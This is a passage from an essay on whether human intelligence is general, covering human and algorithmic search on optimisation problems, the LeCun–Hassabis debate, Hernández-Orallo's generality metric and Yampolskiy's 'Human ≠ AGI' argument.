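A universal measure includes problems with far more options than the small worlds in which people and Q-learning scored about the same in 2011. Optimisation tasks are a convenient way to study these larger problems. The goal is to find the combination of variable settings that scores highest on an objective, which is a rule that assigns a score to every combination. For example, a baker might vary the oven temperature, the amount of yeast and the rising time, and score each loaf by its taste. Researchers call an objective with many variables high-dimensional.

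### Fifty switches

Suppose a box has 50 on/off switches and a display that shows a score for each combination. The switches have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, so someone who tried one every four seconds would need roughly 140 million years to try them all.

If each switch adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others, and the display has no noise, 51 trials are enough to find the best combination. You note the score with every switch off, then flip the switches one at a time and keep each change that raises the score. This takes less than three and a half minutes.

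The switches might also interact in pairs, so that two of them are worth more together than separately. In that case, 1,276 well-chosen trials are enough to work out the whole objective: one for the starting point, 50 for the individual switches and 1,225 for the pairs. The trials take about an hour and a half, though finding the best combination from the results may take a great deal of computing.

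At the other extreme, one combination might score 1 and all the others 0. As with the single 1 hidden among a million boxes, no person or program can do better than try the combinations one by one in some order.

A person could therefore fail with such a box because they can't remember or calculate enough, because they don't know what sort of pattern to look for, or because there is no pattern. Another agent could expect to do better only in the first two cases.

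### Finding the top of an invisible curve

People are very good at this kind of search when there is only one variable and the objective is smooth. Borji and Itti (2013), in *Bayesian optimization explains human active search*, gave 25 invisible curves to 23 undergraduates, none of whom was studying maths or engineering. The students clicked anywhere along an axis running from −300 to 300, saw the height of the curve at that point, and tried to get within 6 units of the highest point. They gained 10 or 20 points for a success and lost one for each click. They succeeded 74 per cent of the time and used an average of 12.8 clicks. Clicking at random the same number of times would succeed about 23 per cent of the time.

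Borji and Itti ran 24 standard algorithms on the same curves, after tuning each for its best accuracy. None matched the students' accuracy with as few tries, and some needed up to a thousand times as many. But one algorithm, DIRECT, which keeps dividing the range into smaller sections, found the highest point more often than the students when given at least 30 tries. The students ranked first only because Borji and Itti weighted accuracy and the number of tries equally.

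The algorithms that behaved most like the students used Bayesian optimisation. After each try, a Bayesian optimiser estimates the curve's height at every point and how uncertain each estimate is. One version adds the two numbers and tries the point with the highest total. A point estimated at 60, give or take 5, scores 65, while one estimated at 50, give or take 20, scores 70. The algorithm tries the second point because it has more chance of being much higher than estimated. In a later experiment, 19 students behaved similarly, choosing uncertain regions for about the first six clicks and then concentrating on the places where the curve was probably highest.

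This strategy depends on the curve being smooth enough for the height at one point to be a guide to the heights nearby. The students found the top of two smooth curves, a Gaussian and an exponential, every time, with about ten clicks each. They found the Dirac function hardest, because it is flat apart from a single spike. They got close enough to the spike to succeed only 26 per cent of the time, with an average of 16.5 clicks. That many random clicks would succeed about 28 per cent of the time, so the students did no better than chance. Nobody could do better without already knowing where the spike was.

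The students also expected curves to be smooth when this misled them. In another experiment, 20 students saw four points on a curve and guessed its height in the middle. On the most complicated curves, their guesses were closer to the estimates of the statistical model behind Bayesian optimisation than to the true height, so people and the model apparently made the same kind of error.

### Many options, few variables

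In *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2018) studied how people search among up to 121 options when they have too few tries to sample them all. Neighbouring options had similar rewards, so a good result in one place was a reason to look nearby. A model very like Bayesian optimisation predicted people's choices well. People tended to generalise too cautiously, as if rewards were similar over shorter distances than they were, but this was sometimes an advantage.

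These tasks had many options but only one or two variables. An 11 by 11 grid has 121 options, slightly fewer than the 128 settings of seven on/off switches. When rewards vary smoothly across the grid, a person who tries one cell also learns something about all its neighbours, which may make up a large part of the grid. *Mapping the unknown*, an earlier study with a two-variable grid, reports that people did better when the rewards varied smoothly than when they varied roughly.

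People don't seem to need to see the options laid out in space. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* compared how the same people searched among options related by position and among options related conceptually. The same model best described their behaviour in both cases, and it indicated that they generalised to the same extent.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how close people come to the ideal. Candelieri, Perego and colleagues (2020) had 60 people look for the maximum of an unknown function of two variables, and concluded in *Modelling Human Active Search in Optimizing Black-box Functions* that Bayesian optimisation was a good general model of how individuals searched. A follow-up, *Uncertainty quantification and exploration-exploitation trade-off in humans* (2021), starts from a mismatch between the model and people's strategies, and hypothesises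 that the mismatch may come partly from the model, including the way it measures uncertainty.

More recent results are also mixed. In *Space Exploration* (2026), people chose where to search among options with related payoffs, and their behaviour closely matched a rational benchmark. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found that people looking for money explored too much because unfamiliar parts of the environment attracted them even when exploring didn't help. The results may differ because *Space Exploration* showed people in a simple way how the payoffs were related. People may search almost optimally when they can see the structure, but less well when they have to discover it.

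### Working out which variables matter

One way to cope with many variables is to ignore most of them. Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015) suggested in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms* that the brain reduces a problem to the variables that predict reward. On each trial of their experiment, people chose between three pictures, each combining a shape, a colour and a texture. Only one of these three variables affected the chance of a reward. For example, a triangle might win 75 per cent of the time and any other shape 25 per cent, whatever its colour or texture. Brain scans suggested that a network involved in controlling attention helped select the relevant variable.

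Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, used eye tracking and brain scans to measure people's attention during a similar task. Such a task is hard for anyone, even with only nine features to choose from, because the outcomes are noisy. If the right feature wins 75 per cent of the time and the others win 25 per cent, one win or loss provides at most 0.19 bits of information. Picking out one feature from nine takes about 3.2 bits, so even a perfect reasoner would need about 17 trials to be nearly sure. If the right feature always won and the others always lost, three or four trials would usually be enough.

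Extra variables would hardly hinder a perfect reasoner if only one of them mattered. With 50 variables and three features for each, about 38 trials could be enough to find the right feature among the 150 candidates. But the reasoner would have to keep track of 50 features of every picture it had chosen. A person who could attend to only a few at a time would lose most of the information in each trial.

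Testing one guess at a time takes less memory. In *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically*, people built icons by choosing a colour, a shape and a texture, or leaving some of these to chance. Between one and three of these variables affected the chance of a reward, which ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. People gradually learned how valuable each feature was and also tested specific guesses about the rule.

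Looking at one feature at a time doesn't work if features matter only in combination. In the task in *Exploring Feature Dimensions to Learn a New Policy*, 29 adults saw figures that were blue or yellow, square or circular, and striped vertically or horizontally. They were told nothing about the rule. Blue squares with vertical stripes and yellow circles with horizontal stripes always won points. Blue squares with horizontal stripes and yellow circles with vertical stripes always lost points. The other four figures won half the time. If all eight figures appear equally often, no colour, shape or stripe direction wins more often than its alternative. A simulation confirmed that the best strategy used all three variables. A person can memorise which of eight figures win, but that would be impossible with 50 two-valued variables.

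### A video game without familiar clues

A video game is also a search with many variables, because the player can make a different choice at every moment. People usually find new games easy, and much of that ease comes from recognising what is on the screen. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured this by changing how a game looked while keeping its rules and layout the same. Without instructions, players had to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. A different group of 120 people played each version.

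| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the confusing background, but no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, with decoys everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 |
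| All these clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone got the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the clues hidden, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The true average completion time for that version may be longer than 20 minutes, because many players gave up and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay to keep others playing.

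Dubey and colleagues wanted to check that the changes hadn't just made the game harder to see, so they tested a learning program that started with no knowledge of keys or ladders. It couldn't solve the full game but could solve a smaller one. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the program, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its type of neural network, which has a built-in assumption of visual similarity.

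The results show how much people depend on prior knowledge, but they don't show that people without it learn worse than programs. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The program needed about 4 million with either. At the rate people played that game, 20 minutes would be roughly 65,000 actions, still far fewer than the program needed for the easier task. People lost most of their speed without the clues, but they may still have learned much faster than the learning programs of 2018.

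Prior knowledge can also make people do worse than chance. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the aim was to reach the princess, and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed several rewards hidden in empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Quantum Moves

For a few years, ordinary people playing the game Quantum Moves seemed to beat computers at a difficult optimisation problem in quantum physics. The player moves a laser beam to fetch an atom, which looks like liquid in a well, and carries it to a target as fast as possible without spilling any. *Exploring the Quantum Speed Limit with Computer Games* (Sørensen et al., 2015, published in *Nature* in 2016) reported that players had succeeded where purely numerical methods failed. Its best results came from using players' solutions as starting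 points for an algorithm.

The physicist Dries Sels doubted that the problem was so hard for a computer. In *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (2017), he divided the beam's journey into 40 steps and allowed 128 positions at each, which gives about 10⁸⁴ possible paths. His program started with a random path, tried all 128 positions at one step while holding the other 39 steps fixed, and kept the best. It then did the same with the other steps until no single change improved the path.

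The same method solves the box of 50 switches, but here the steps affect one another, so the program has to go over them several times. One pass required 5,120 evaluations, which took a few seconds on a laptop. A person who spent four seconds on each would need nearly six hours. Of 100 runs from random starting paths, many settled after about four passes, and the slowest took 22. The best final result was only 1 per cent better than the worst, so the program didn't need a person to give it a good starting point.

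*Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (Grønlund, 2019) confirmed that Sels's method did much better than any player. So did gradient ascent, a standard method that repeatedly changes a path in whichever direction improves the score. *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation* (Grønlund, 2020) traced the original algorithm's poor performance entirely to one wrong sign in a calculation. With that sign corrected, the algorithm did about as well as the others and better than all the players.

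*Nature* retracted the original paper in July 2020 at its authors' request, according to an editor's note on Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*. In ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, the team behind the game acknowledges that the corrected algorithm alone performed roughly as well as players and algorithm combined, and that the central problem was not computationally complex.

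The players had still found some surprisingly good solutions to a problem with at least 40 variables. Sels argues that this is because quantum effects hardly matter here and the best strategy is the obvious one of moving the liquid without spilling it, which is familiar to anyone who has carried a full cup. The designers had turned an unfamiliar objective into a familiar one, and ScienceAtHome suggests that much of the challenge lies in finding the right interface. The same players would probably have done far worse on the same mathematical problem if the screen had shown 40 unlabelled sliders and a number.

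### What happens as the number of variables grows

Optimisation algorithms also get worse as variables are added, so it is hard to say how much of people's difficulty is specific to people. *A black-box optimization method with polynomial-based kernels and quadratic-optimization annealing* (2025) tests a new optimiser on two standard functions whose lowest possible value is zero. As the number of variables rose from 5 to 80, the average value it reached rose from 1.6 to 243 on the function with many dips, and from 1.1 to 3,950 on the function with a single long valley. Both functions add up more terms when there are more variables, but even after dividing by the number of variables, the results were about 10 and 220 times worse. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the method that resembles human search, seemed to do reasonably well on the single-valley function only up to about 20 variables.

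No algorithm performs best on every objective, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compares three optimisers on three 100-variable functions, and their relative performance depends on the function. The optimiser that explored least did best on one of them. So even if people ranked below an optimiser on one such function, they might rank above it on another.

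Borji and Itti left open how their students' success would carry over to more variables. No study yet seems to have tested people and optimisers on the same meaningless objectives while increasing the number of variables from one or two to dozens. In the existing experiments, people searched simple functions with one or two variables, while algorithms searched functions with up to 100.

Anyone who thought of changing one switch at a time could optimise a noise-free box of 50 independent switches while remembering only the current score. Noise would make the task much harder. Suppose flipping a switch changes the true score by 1, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 3. Taking 72 readings at the starting point and 72 more for each switch would give the right direction for each effect about 98 per cent of the time, but it would require 3,672 readings, or about four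 hours.

A statistician could get the same accuracy from 144 readings, in under ten minutes, by following a plan that changes many switches between readings. Each switch would be on in half the readings and balanced against all the others, so every reading would provide information about all 50. Hardly anyone could keep the results in their head and calculate 50 differences between averages. People would therefore fail because they couldn't remember and calculate enough, even though the structure was simple and they knew what it was.

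Borji and Itti's students needed little memory because their earlier clicks stayed on the screen. Players of the fully disguised video game lacked knowledge and also said they had to memorise the layout. A player who recognises a ladder does not need to remember what happens there. An experiment on 50 switches could separate lack of knowledge from the demands on memory by giving some people a complete record of their results and telling others that the switches worked independently. A third box with random scores would show how well people did when there was nothing to learn.

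### How typical these objectives are

Experimenters mostly choose objectives with the structure they want to study, such as nearby points having similar scores or only one variable mattering. A computable objective need not have either property. A universal prior gives more weight to short programs, but a short program can produce scores that differ sharply between nearby points.

Suppose the score for a whole number from 0 to 100 is the remainder when 37 times that number is divided by 101. The first four scores are 0, 37, 74 and 10. The number 30 has the highest score, 100, but its neighbours 29 and 31 score only 63 and 36. A Bayesian optimiser that expects a smooth curve would get little help from the scores of nearby numbers. A person who tried the first few numbers in order might notice that each score is 37 more than the last, minus 101 whenever the total would pass 100, and could work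 out the best number without trying it. But people would be unlikely to see the pattern if the rule were slightly more complicated or if they tried numbers in a different order.

The experiments on curves and grids are also simpler than most of the environments in the Legg–Hutter score, because the reward for a choice doesn't depend on earlier choices. The video game is closer to those environments, since players had to get the key before the door would open. But even its most disguised version kept gravity and the normal arrow keys. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard to finish, although they had designed it and played an earlier version hundreds of times.

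## Are people general in a weaker sense?

Most people who call humans generally intelligent mean something weaker than doing well in every computable environment. They usually mean that people could learn anything given enough time, that they acquire an unusually wide range of skills, or that they can do nearly everything below a certain level of difficulty. Whether any of these claims is true depends partly on what counts as the agent, which could be a person alone, a person with a notebook or a computer, or a whole society.

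### Learning anything, given enough time

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether people could in principle learn anything. Yann LeCun started the argument on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), by saying that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to The Decoder, he complained that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, in which players have to explore a tree of possible moves, and people are too slow and have too little memory to explore much of it. With about 30 legal moves in each position, the next four moves could go in about 30⁴, or 810,000, ways.

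Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in what it is learning. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he described human brains as approximate Turing machines. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

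Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues gave a fuller answer in February 2026. They deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take the first to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and the second, as Hassabis uses it, to mean adapting to any computable task, given time and resources. They say that people can do neither. They doubt that a brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine, but argue that even if it were, a person with finite memory, time and attention could represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions.

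### The bar is too low or too high

Hassabis's definition is easy to satisfy. Yurii Rogozhin designed a universal Turing machine with four states and six symbols, so its rules fit in a table with 24 entries. With an endless tape, it could run any program, however slowly.

Running someone else's program is different from learning, but a learner can be very simple too. One such learner predicts a sequence of binary digits by going through all possible programs, shortest first, running more of them and for longer as the sequence continues. It predicts the next digit using the first program that fits the digits so far. On any sequence that a program can calculate reasonably quickly, this learner eventually stops making mistakes. But if the right program is 100 bits long, checking 2¹⁰⁰ candidates at a trillion a second would take about 40 billion years. Few people would call such a learner generally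 intelligent, yet it comes about as close to Hassabis's definition as anything can. Nothing computable satisfies the definition completely, because Legg proved that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

One reply is that even a low bar excludes some things. A pocket calculator can't run arbitrary programs however long you wait, and no chimpanzee has learned to carry out written ones. Perhaps gaining the ability to run arbitrary programs was the step that mattered.

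But people need help to meet that standard. When Turing described his machine in 1936, he modelled it on a person calculating on paper. Without paper, very few people could multiply two ten-digit numbers. Even with paper, someone who completed one step a second would need about 32 years to do the billion steps that a laptop can do in about a second. Hassabis's definition therefore fits an imaginary person with unlimited paper and time better than it fits any real person.

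The argument about tiny fractions has the opposite fault, because it excludes everything. Suppose the box of 50 switches now has a light instead of a score, and a rule determines whether the light is on for each combination. A rule is a list of 2⁵⁰ binary digits, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, so there are 2 to the power of 2⁵⁰ possible rules. A device with 10¹⁵ bits of memory has 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ possible states, so it can represent at most that many rules, which is less than one in 2 to the power of 10¹⁴. A computer that stored a bit on every atom in the observable universe would have the same problem with 270 switches.

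If representing a tiny fraction of functions makes people specialised, every machine that anyone could build is specialised as well.

Goldfeder and colleagues would accept that no machine is general in this sense, since they call universal generality a myth in practical terms. They add that if an agent with finite energy tried to learn infinitely many tasks, it would have almost no energy for each. That would be a problem only if the agent had to prepare for every task in advance. A student, for example, can wait until she has chosen a profession and then put most of her effort into training for it.

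### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim, more specifically, that people adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in evolution and badly to many others. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player of all time, who they argue is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays much better than he does is not particularly difficult with modern computers, so chess at that level is not an especially hard computation, yet no human can reach it.

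Comparing people with specialised programs is fairer than comparing them with an ideal agent, because the programs exist. The comparison shows that people can't adapt to every task at a high level. But a person can lose to a specialist without being one, just as a decathlete usually loses to a sprinter over 100 metres. Deep Blue, despite its strength at chess, came near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's ranking.

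Chess is also hard to reconcile with the claim about evolution. None of our ancestors had to play it to survive, but with practice, people can learn to beat beginners every time. One could reply that chess relies on planning and abstract thinking, which did help our ancestors. But if every skill people learn counts as something evolution prepared them for, no human achievement could be evidence against the claim.

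The same paper mentions echolocation, which some animals do far better than people. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though much less precisely than a bat. As in chess, people can make real progress on a task that evolution didn't prepare them for but still fall far short of what is possible.

LeCun and Hassabis were also judging different agents. Carlsen plays chess without help, but no single person could design and build a 747. A society that includes programmers and their computers is extremely good at chess.

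### Hundreds of occupations

The second defence of human generality is that people can learn many different things. In a comment about evolution under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, someone, possibly Wei Dai, argued to Armstrong that people can specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, and did so before evolution produced any specialised intelligence for them. This ability needs explaining if a general intelligence that then specialises is a poor way to succeed in a field.

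Armstrong replied that a minimum of understanding and planning can achieve a lot. He added that human societies took a long time to become powerful, as each generation built on what earlier ones had learned. Another comment extends his reply by arguing that if evolution raises a species' intelligence slowly and a little understanding is enough to set off rapid technological progress, that progress will begin soon after the species becomes barely capable of it. The species could then have chemical engineers while still being a poor general intelligence on an absolute scale. If that happened to humans, they could score low on a universal measure despite having mastered hundreds of fields.

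Another reader suggested that people can learn a new subject only if they can translate it into something their brains already handle. That would explain why the familiar look of Quantum Moves helped its players so much. It would also mean that the number of occupations overstates how many basically different things people can do.

A long list of occupations can't show what share of all possible subjects people can learn, because it includes only subjects in which somebody made progress. LeCun made a similar point at a summit in India in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes him as saying that we think we're general because "we can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand". But his examples of human weaknesses were route planning, chess and solving equations, which people understand well enough to write programs for, so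 people can discover at least some of their own weaknesses.

The list also describes a society, since no individual masters hundreds of fields. But the same child could have grown up to be a chemist, a lawyer or a carpenter. This claim is hard to test, because each person has only one childhood and most tests measure what people can already do.

### Universal explainers and permanent mysteries

The physicist David Deutsch makes the strongest claim about human breadth. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He thinks a more powerful mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and that people can add to both with computers. He argues that anything still beyond us would have to be inexplicable, and that believing in such things amounts to believing in the supernatural.

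The argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding it. If an alien's understanding of physics consisted of a program that takes 10¹⁵ steps to run, a large enough team could work through it on paper over many generations, each person doing small sums, without anyone learning any physics. The philosopher John Searle made a similar objection in 1980, when he imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word. One could reply that the whole system of people and paper would understand the physics, but that would make the system the universal explainer, rather than any person in it.

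Noam Chomsky thinks that human understanding has limits, just as a rat's does. A rat can learn complicated mazes, but not one that requires it to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't form the idea of a prime number. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which may always be beyond them. He also argues that limits come with abilities. The inborn structure that lets a child learn a language from scattered examples makes other conceivable languages much harder to learn.

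The philosopher Colin McGinn applied this idea to consciousness in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). We can observe our experiences by looking inward and neurons by examining a brain, but neither method shows us both. McGinn argues that neither could ever give us the concept that connects them. He doesn't think anything supernatural is involved, since a different kind of mind might find the connection obvious.

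Tools would not help with this kind of limit. A rat with more memory still wouldn't solve the prime-number maze, because it lacks the concept of a prime number. Deutsch and Chomsky therefore disagree about whether people's limits are the kind that computers can remove.

The comparison with rats makes limits on human understanding plausible but doesn't show where they are. We can describe exactly what the rat fails to grasp, but for ourselves we can only point to unanswered questions, and many such questions have later turned out to be ordinary problems. Physicists have also developed accurate theories of atoms, which our ancestors never had to deal with, so any limit must lie well beyond everyday experience. Chomsky answers that scientists since Newton have settled for theories they can understand and given up on making the world itself intelligible.

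### What the g factor leaves open

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong calls the g factor a misnomer because it reflects how people's various abilities are correlated, not how many domains they cover. On this view, it isn't evidence of breadth. He thinks it comes from a correlation between specialised parts of the mind, and he doubts that these parts work together as they would in a real general intelligence, which could, for example, use mathematics to model human relationships.

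The g factor has little to do with breadth. Suppose people can do, on average, 12 of the 20 tasks in a set of tests, and the examiner adds 1,000 tasks that nobody can do. The average share completed falls from 60 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the g factor doesn't change, because everyone scores zero on the new tasks.

The factor is also a property of a group, not of any one person. Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *I.G* that someone can score high on it and still fail every task of a particular kind. He gives the example of two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each, while the other scores 1 on four and 0 on the fifth. The first agent seems more general unless the fifth task is far harder than the others. In that case, the second agent may have reached its limit, and the first must be making mistakes on easy tasks.

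### Doing everything up to a certain difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) turned that idea into a formal measure in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They separate capability, or how much an agent can do, from generality, or how evenly it performs across tasks. A fully general agent can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

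To measure this, one first needs a difficulty for each task. For each difficulty *h*, one then finds the proportion of tasks that the agent gets right, ψ(*h*). The agent's capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve of ψ(*h*). Next one calculates *M*, the area under the curve of *h* × ψ(*h*), which is larger when more of the agent's successes are on hard tasks. The "spread" of the successes is

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

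and generality is 1/S.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent does every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it, while another does half the tasks at every difficulty. Both have a capability of 5. For the first agent, *M* is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. For the second, *M* is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. A third agent that does only the tasks above difficulty 5 has the same capability and a generality of about 0.14. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also convert generality to a scale from −1 to 1, on which these three agents score 1, 0 and −1.

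They argue that limited resources favour generality. If easy and hard tasks are equally common and equally rewarding, an animal with a small brain gains more from two easy skills than from one hard skill that takes up as much of its brain as both easy ones together.

Generality in this sense is also easy to achieve without much capability. An agent that could do every task up to difficulty 0.1 and nothing else would score 1 for generality. The paper separates the two quantities so that one can describe, for instance, an assistant that does a wide range of things but only very simple ones.

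### How general people turn out to be

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated the generality of 496 people who each attempted 23 mazes. In each maze, people had to find a path through a lattice that collected as many yellow dots as possible, and difficulty depended on features such as the maze's size. Their average generality was 0.31. About 13 per cent scored below zero, which means they tended to fail the easier mazes. The researchers suspect some of these people used strategies that work only on certain mazes, such as always staying near the middle.

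In the same data, no single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the differences in performance, so the group had no strong general factor (g). Yet some individuals were very general, so a person can evidently be general in this sense even if the group has no strong g.

The researchers also used results from 48 people who took the C-test, whose difficulty levels don't depend on how people perform. The average was 0.45. People who solved harder sequences also tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36. Two simple programs that look for regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable but less general than most people, because they missed other kinds of simple patterns. This is fairly good evidence that people's failures follow a neutral measure of difficulty, at least for letter sequences.

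In a comparison with Q-learning, people and the algorithm again had similar capability, but this time the algorithm was more general. The data came from 140 sessions in a test of people and simple learning algorithms, a number that matches the 20 people and seven small worlds of the 2011 experiment.

People scored higher than macaques and six neural networks of the time in both capability and generality on a test of recognising distorted images of objects. Only the people and the monkeys always got more than 60 per cent right on the easiest images, where guessing would get 50. But the images covered a narrow range of difficulty, and the human results combined answers from 1,472 people, compared with five monkeys.

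Scores from different tests are weak evidence of who is more general overall. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells averaged 0.28, almost the same as the people in the mazes. A set of 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species averaged 0.75 under one definition of difficulty and 0.84 under another, but these higher scores don't mean the programs are more general than people. The scores measure how evenly an agent performs within a test, so they can indicate breadth only if the test is broad, and each of these tests covered one kind of task.

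### Who decides what is difficult?

The results also depend on the definition of difficulty. If a task counts as easy when most people can do it, people will look general almost automatically, because the tasks they fail will count as hard. A bat that was excellent at echolocation but unable to read would look very uneven on the same scale.

A definition based on computation avoids this problem but may be harsh on people. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what people find easy, such as moving around, is hard for computers, while some of what people find hard is easy for them. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit multiplications plus some addition, whereas recognising a friend's face can take a computer billions of operations. An unaided person who can recognise the face but can't do the multiplication succeeds at the computationally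 harder task and fails at the easier one, which lowers their generality. Chess has a similar effect if playing well takes little computation. The letter sequences wouldn't show this pattern because they don't include tasks like recognising faces.

People could do the multiplication with pencil and paper, so tools can change their generality as well as their capability. Suppose a person alone can do 60 per cent of tasks up to difficulty 5 and 20 per cent of those from 5 to 10. Their capability is 4 and their generality is about 0.27. If a notebook lets them do all of the easier tasks, their capability rises to 6 and their generality to 0.5. If a specialised program instead raises only their success on the harder tasks, to 60 per cent, their capability also rises to 6, but their generality falls to about 0.2.

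Armstrong thought that societies, organisations and people with computers come closer to general intelligence than individuals do. But he noted in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* that these combinations have their own blind spots. People and computers misunderstand each other, and institutions suffer from bad incentives.

Armstrong also used invented numbers to show how combining different kinds of intelligence could fail. In his model, an agent has scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. An agent with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. Combining it perfectly with an agent that scores 5, 100 and 5 would produce scores of 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000. But if the two interfered with each other and the resulting scores were 21, 21 and 5, the power would be 2,205, less than either had alone.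 Armstrong was thinking of a single brain, but the same thing could happen to a committee.

Another question is how much help a person can have before the ability is no longer theirs. A notebook stores only what its owner works out, whereas a chess engine chooses the moves. If the engine counts as part of the person, so does any other machine the person can switch on, and comparing people with machines becomes impossible.

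## Is human performance a poor reference for general intelligence?

Researchers use human performance as a reference in at least four ways: as proof that a certain degree of generality is possible, as a unit of measurement, as a target for machines, and as an upper limit. The claim that people are specialists affects each use differently. A good marathon time proves that a person can run 42 kilometres in a little over two hours. A coach can also use it as a unit, by describing another runner as 10 per cent slower, or as a target for next year. But it isn't a limit on how fast anything can cover the distance, because a car takes about 25 minutes.

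### Tasks that no person can learn

Human performance is hardest to defend as an upper limit. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company that releases a human-level AI. The AI can't multiply 317 by 913, and the company explains that most people can't either. He uses the story to distinguish human-level AI from AGI, which he thinks would be far more capable.

Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By that definition, people aren't general if some machine can learn even one task that no person can. His candidates are tasks that specialised programs could already do in 2020, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing, or predicting from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke.

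He also quotes a thought experiment by LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them and inserted a device that reconnected them in a random but fixed order, scrambling the image. LeCun says that even someone who had this operation in infancy would never learn to see as well as other people. The scrambling loses no information, and a neural network with no assumptions about which pixels are neighbours would learn scrambled images as easily as normal ones. But on normal images, that network usually does worse than one that expects nearby pixels to be related. Human vision seems to rely on a similar assumption, which is a weakness only when it is false.

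These examples make it likely that machines can learn some things that unaided people can't, but they don't prove it. Yampolskiy asks how anyone could know what people can't learn. He suggests estimating how fast a person can process information and showing that 120 years wouldn't be enough to learn the task, but he doesn't do this calculation for any of his examples.

Yampolskiy's definition also excludes too much. Legg proved that every computable predictor fails on some sequence that another predictor can learn, so no computable agent is general under this definition. Yampolskiy restricts AGI to things an agent can learn efficiently, but this doesn't obviously help, because producing Legg's sequence takes little more computing than running the predictor that fails on it.

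Yampolskiy also claims that AI may already be smarter than any individual person on Legg's definition of intelligence. A single agent could in theory combine all the programs that translate, play games and write poetry, whereas nobody can merge the skills of two people. But no such agent existed in 2020, and its rank would depend on how heavily those tasks were weighted. He adds that the no-free-lunch theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that chose the right algorithm for each problem. This is wrong because a rule for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, so it would do no better on average than any other if all problems were weighted equally.

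### People as proof that some generality is possible

Despite Yampolskiy's examples, the human brain is still proof of what is possible. A brain that uses about 20 watts can learn chemistry, carpentry or chess. If people are specialists, they still prove that a more limited kind of generality is possible, and they provide no evidence against a broader kind.

In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use individual people as their standard. They point out that "anything a human can do" is ambiguous. If it means matching the top expert in every field, no individual qualifies. Marie Curie won Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry but wasn't an expert in number theory. If it means being competent at everything, Einstein fails because he couldn't speak Mandarin. Chen and colleagues think general intelligence requires enough breadth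 and depth, not mastery of every task, and they argue that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already meet that standard.

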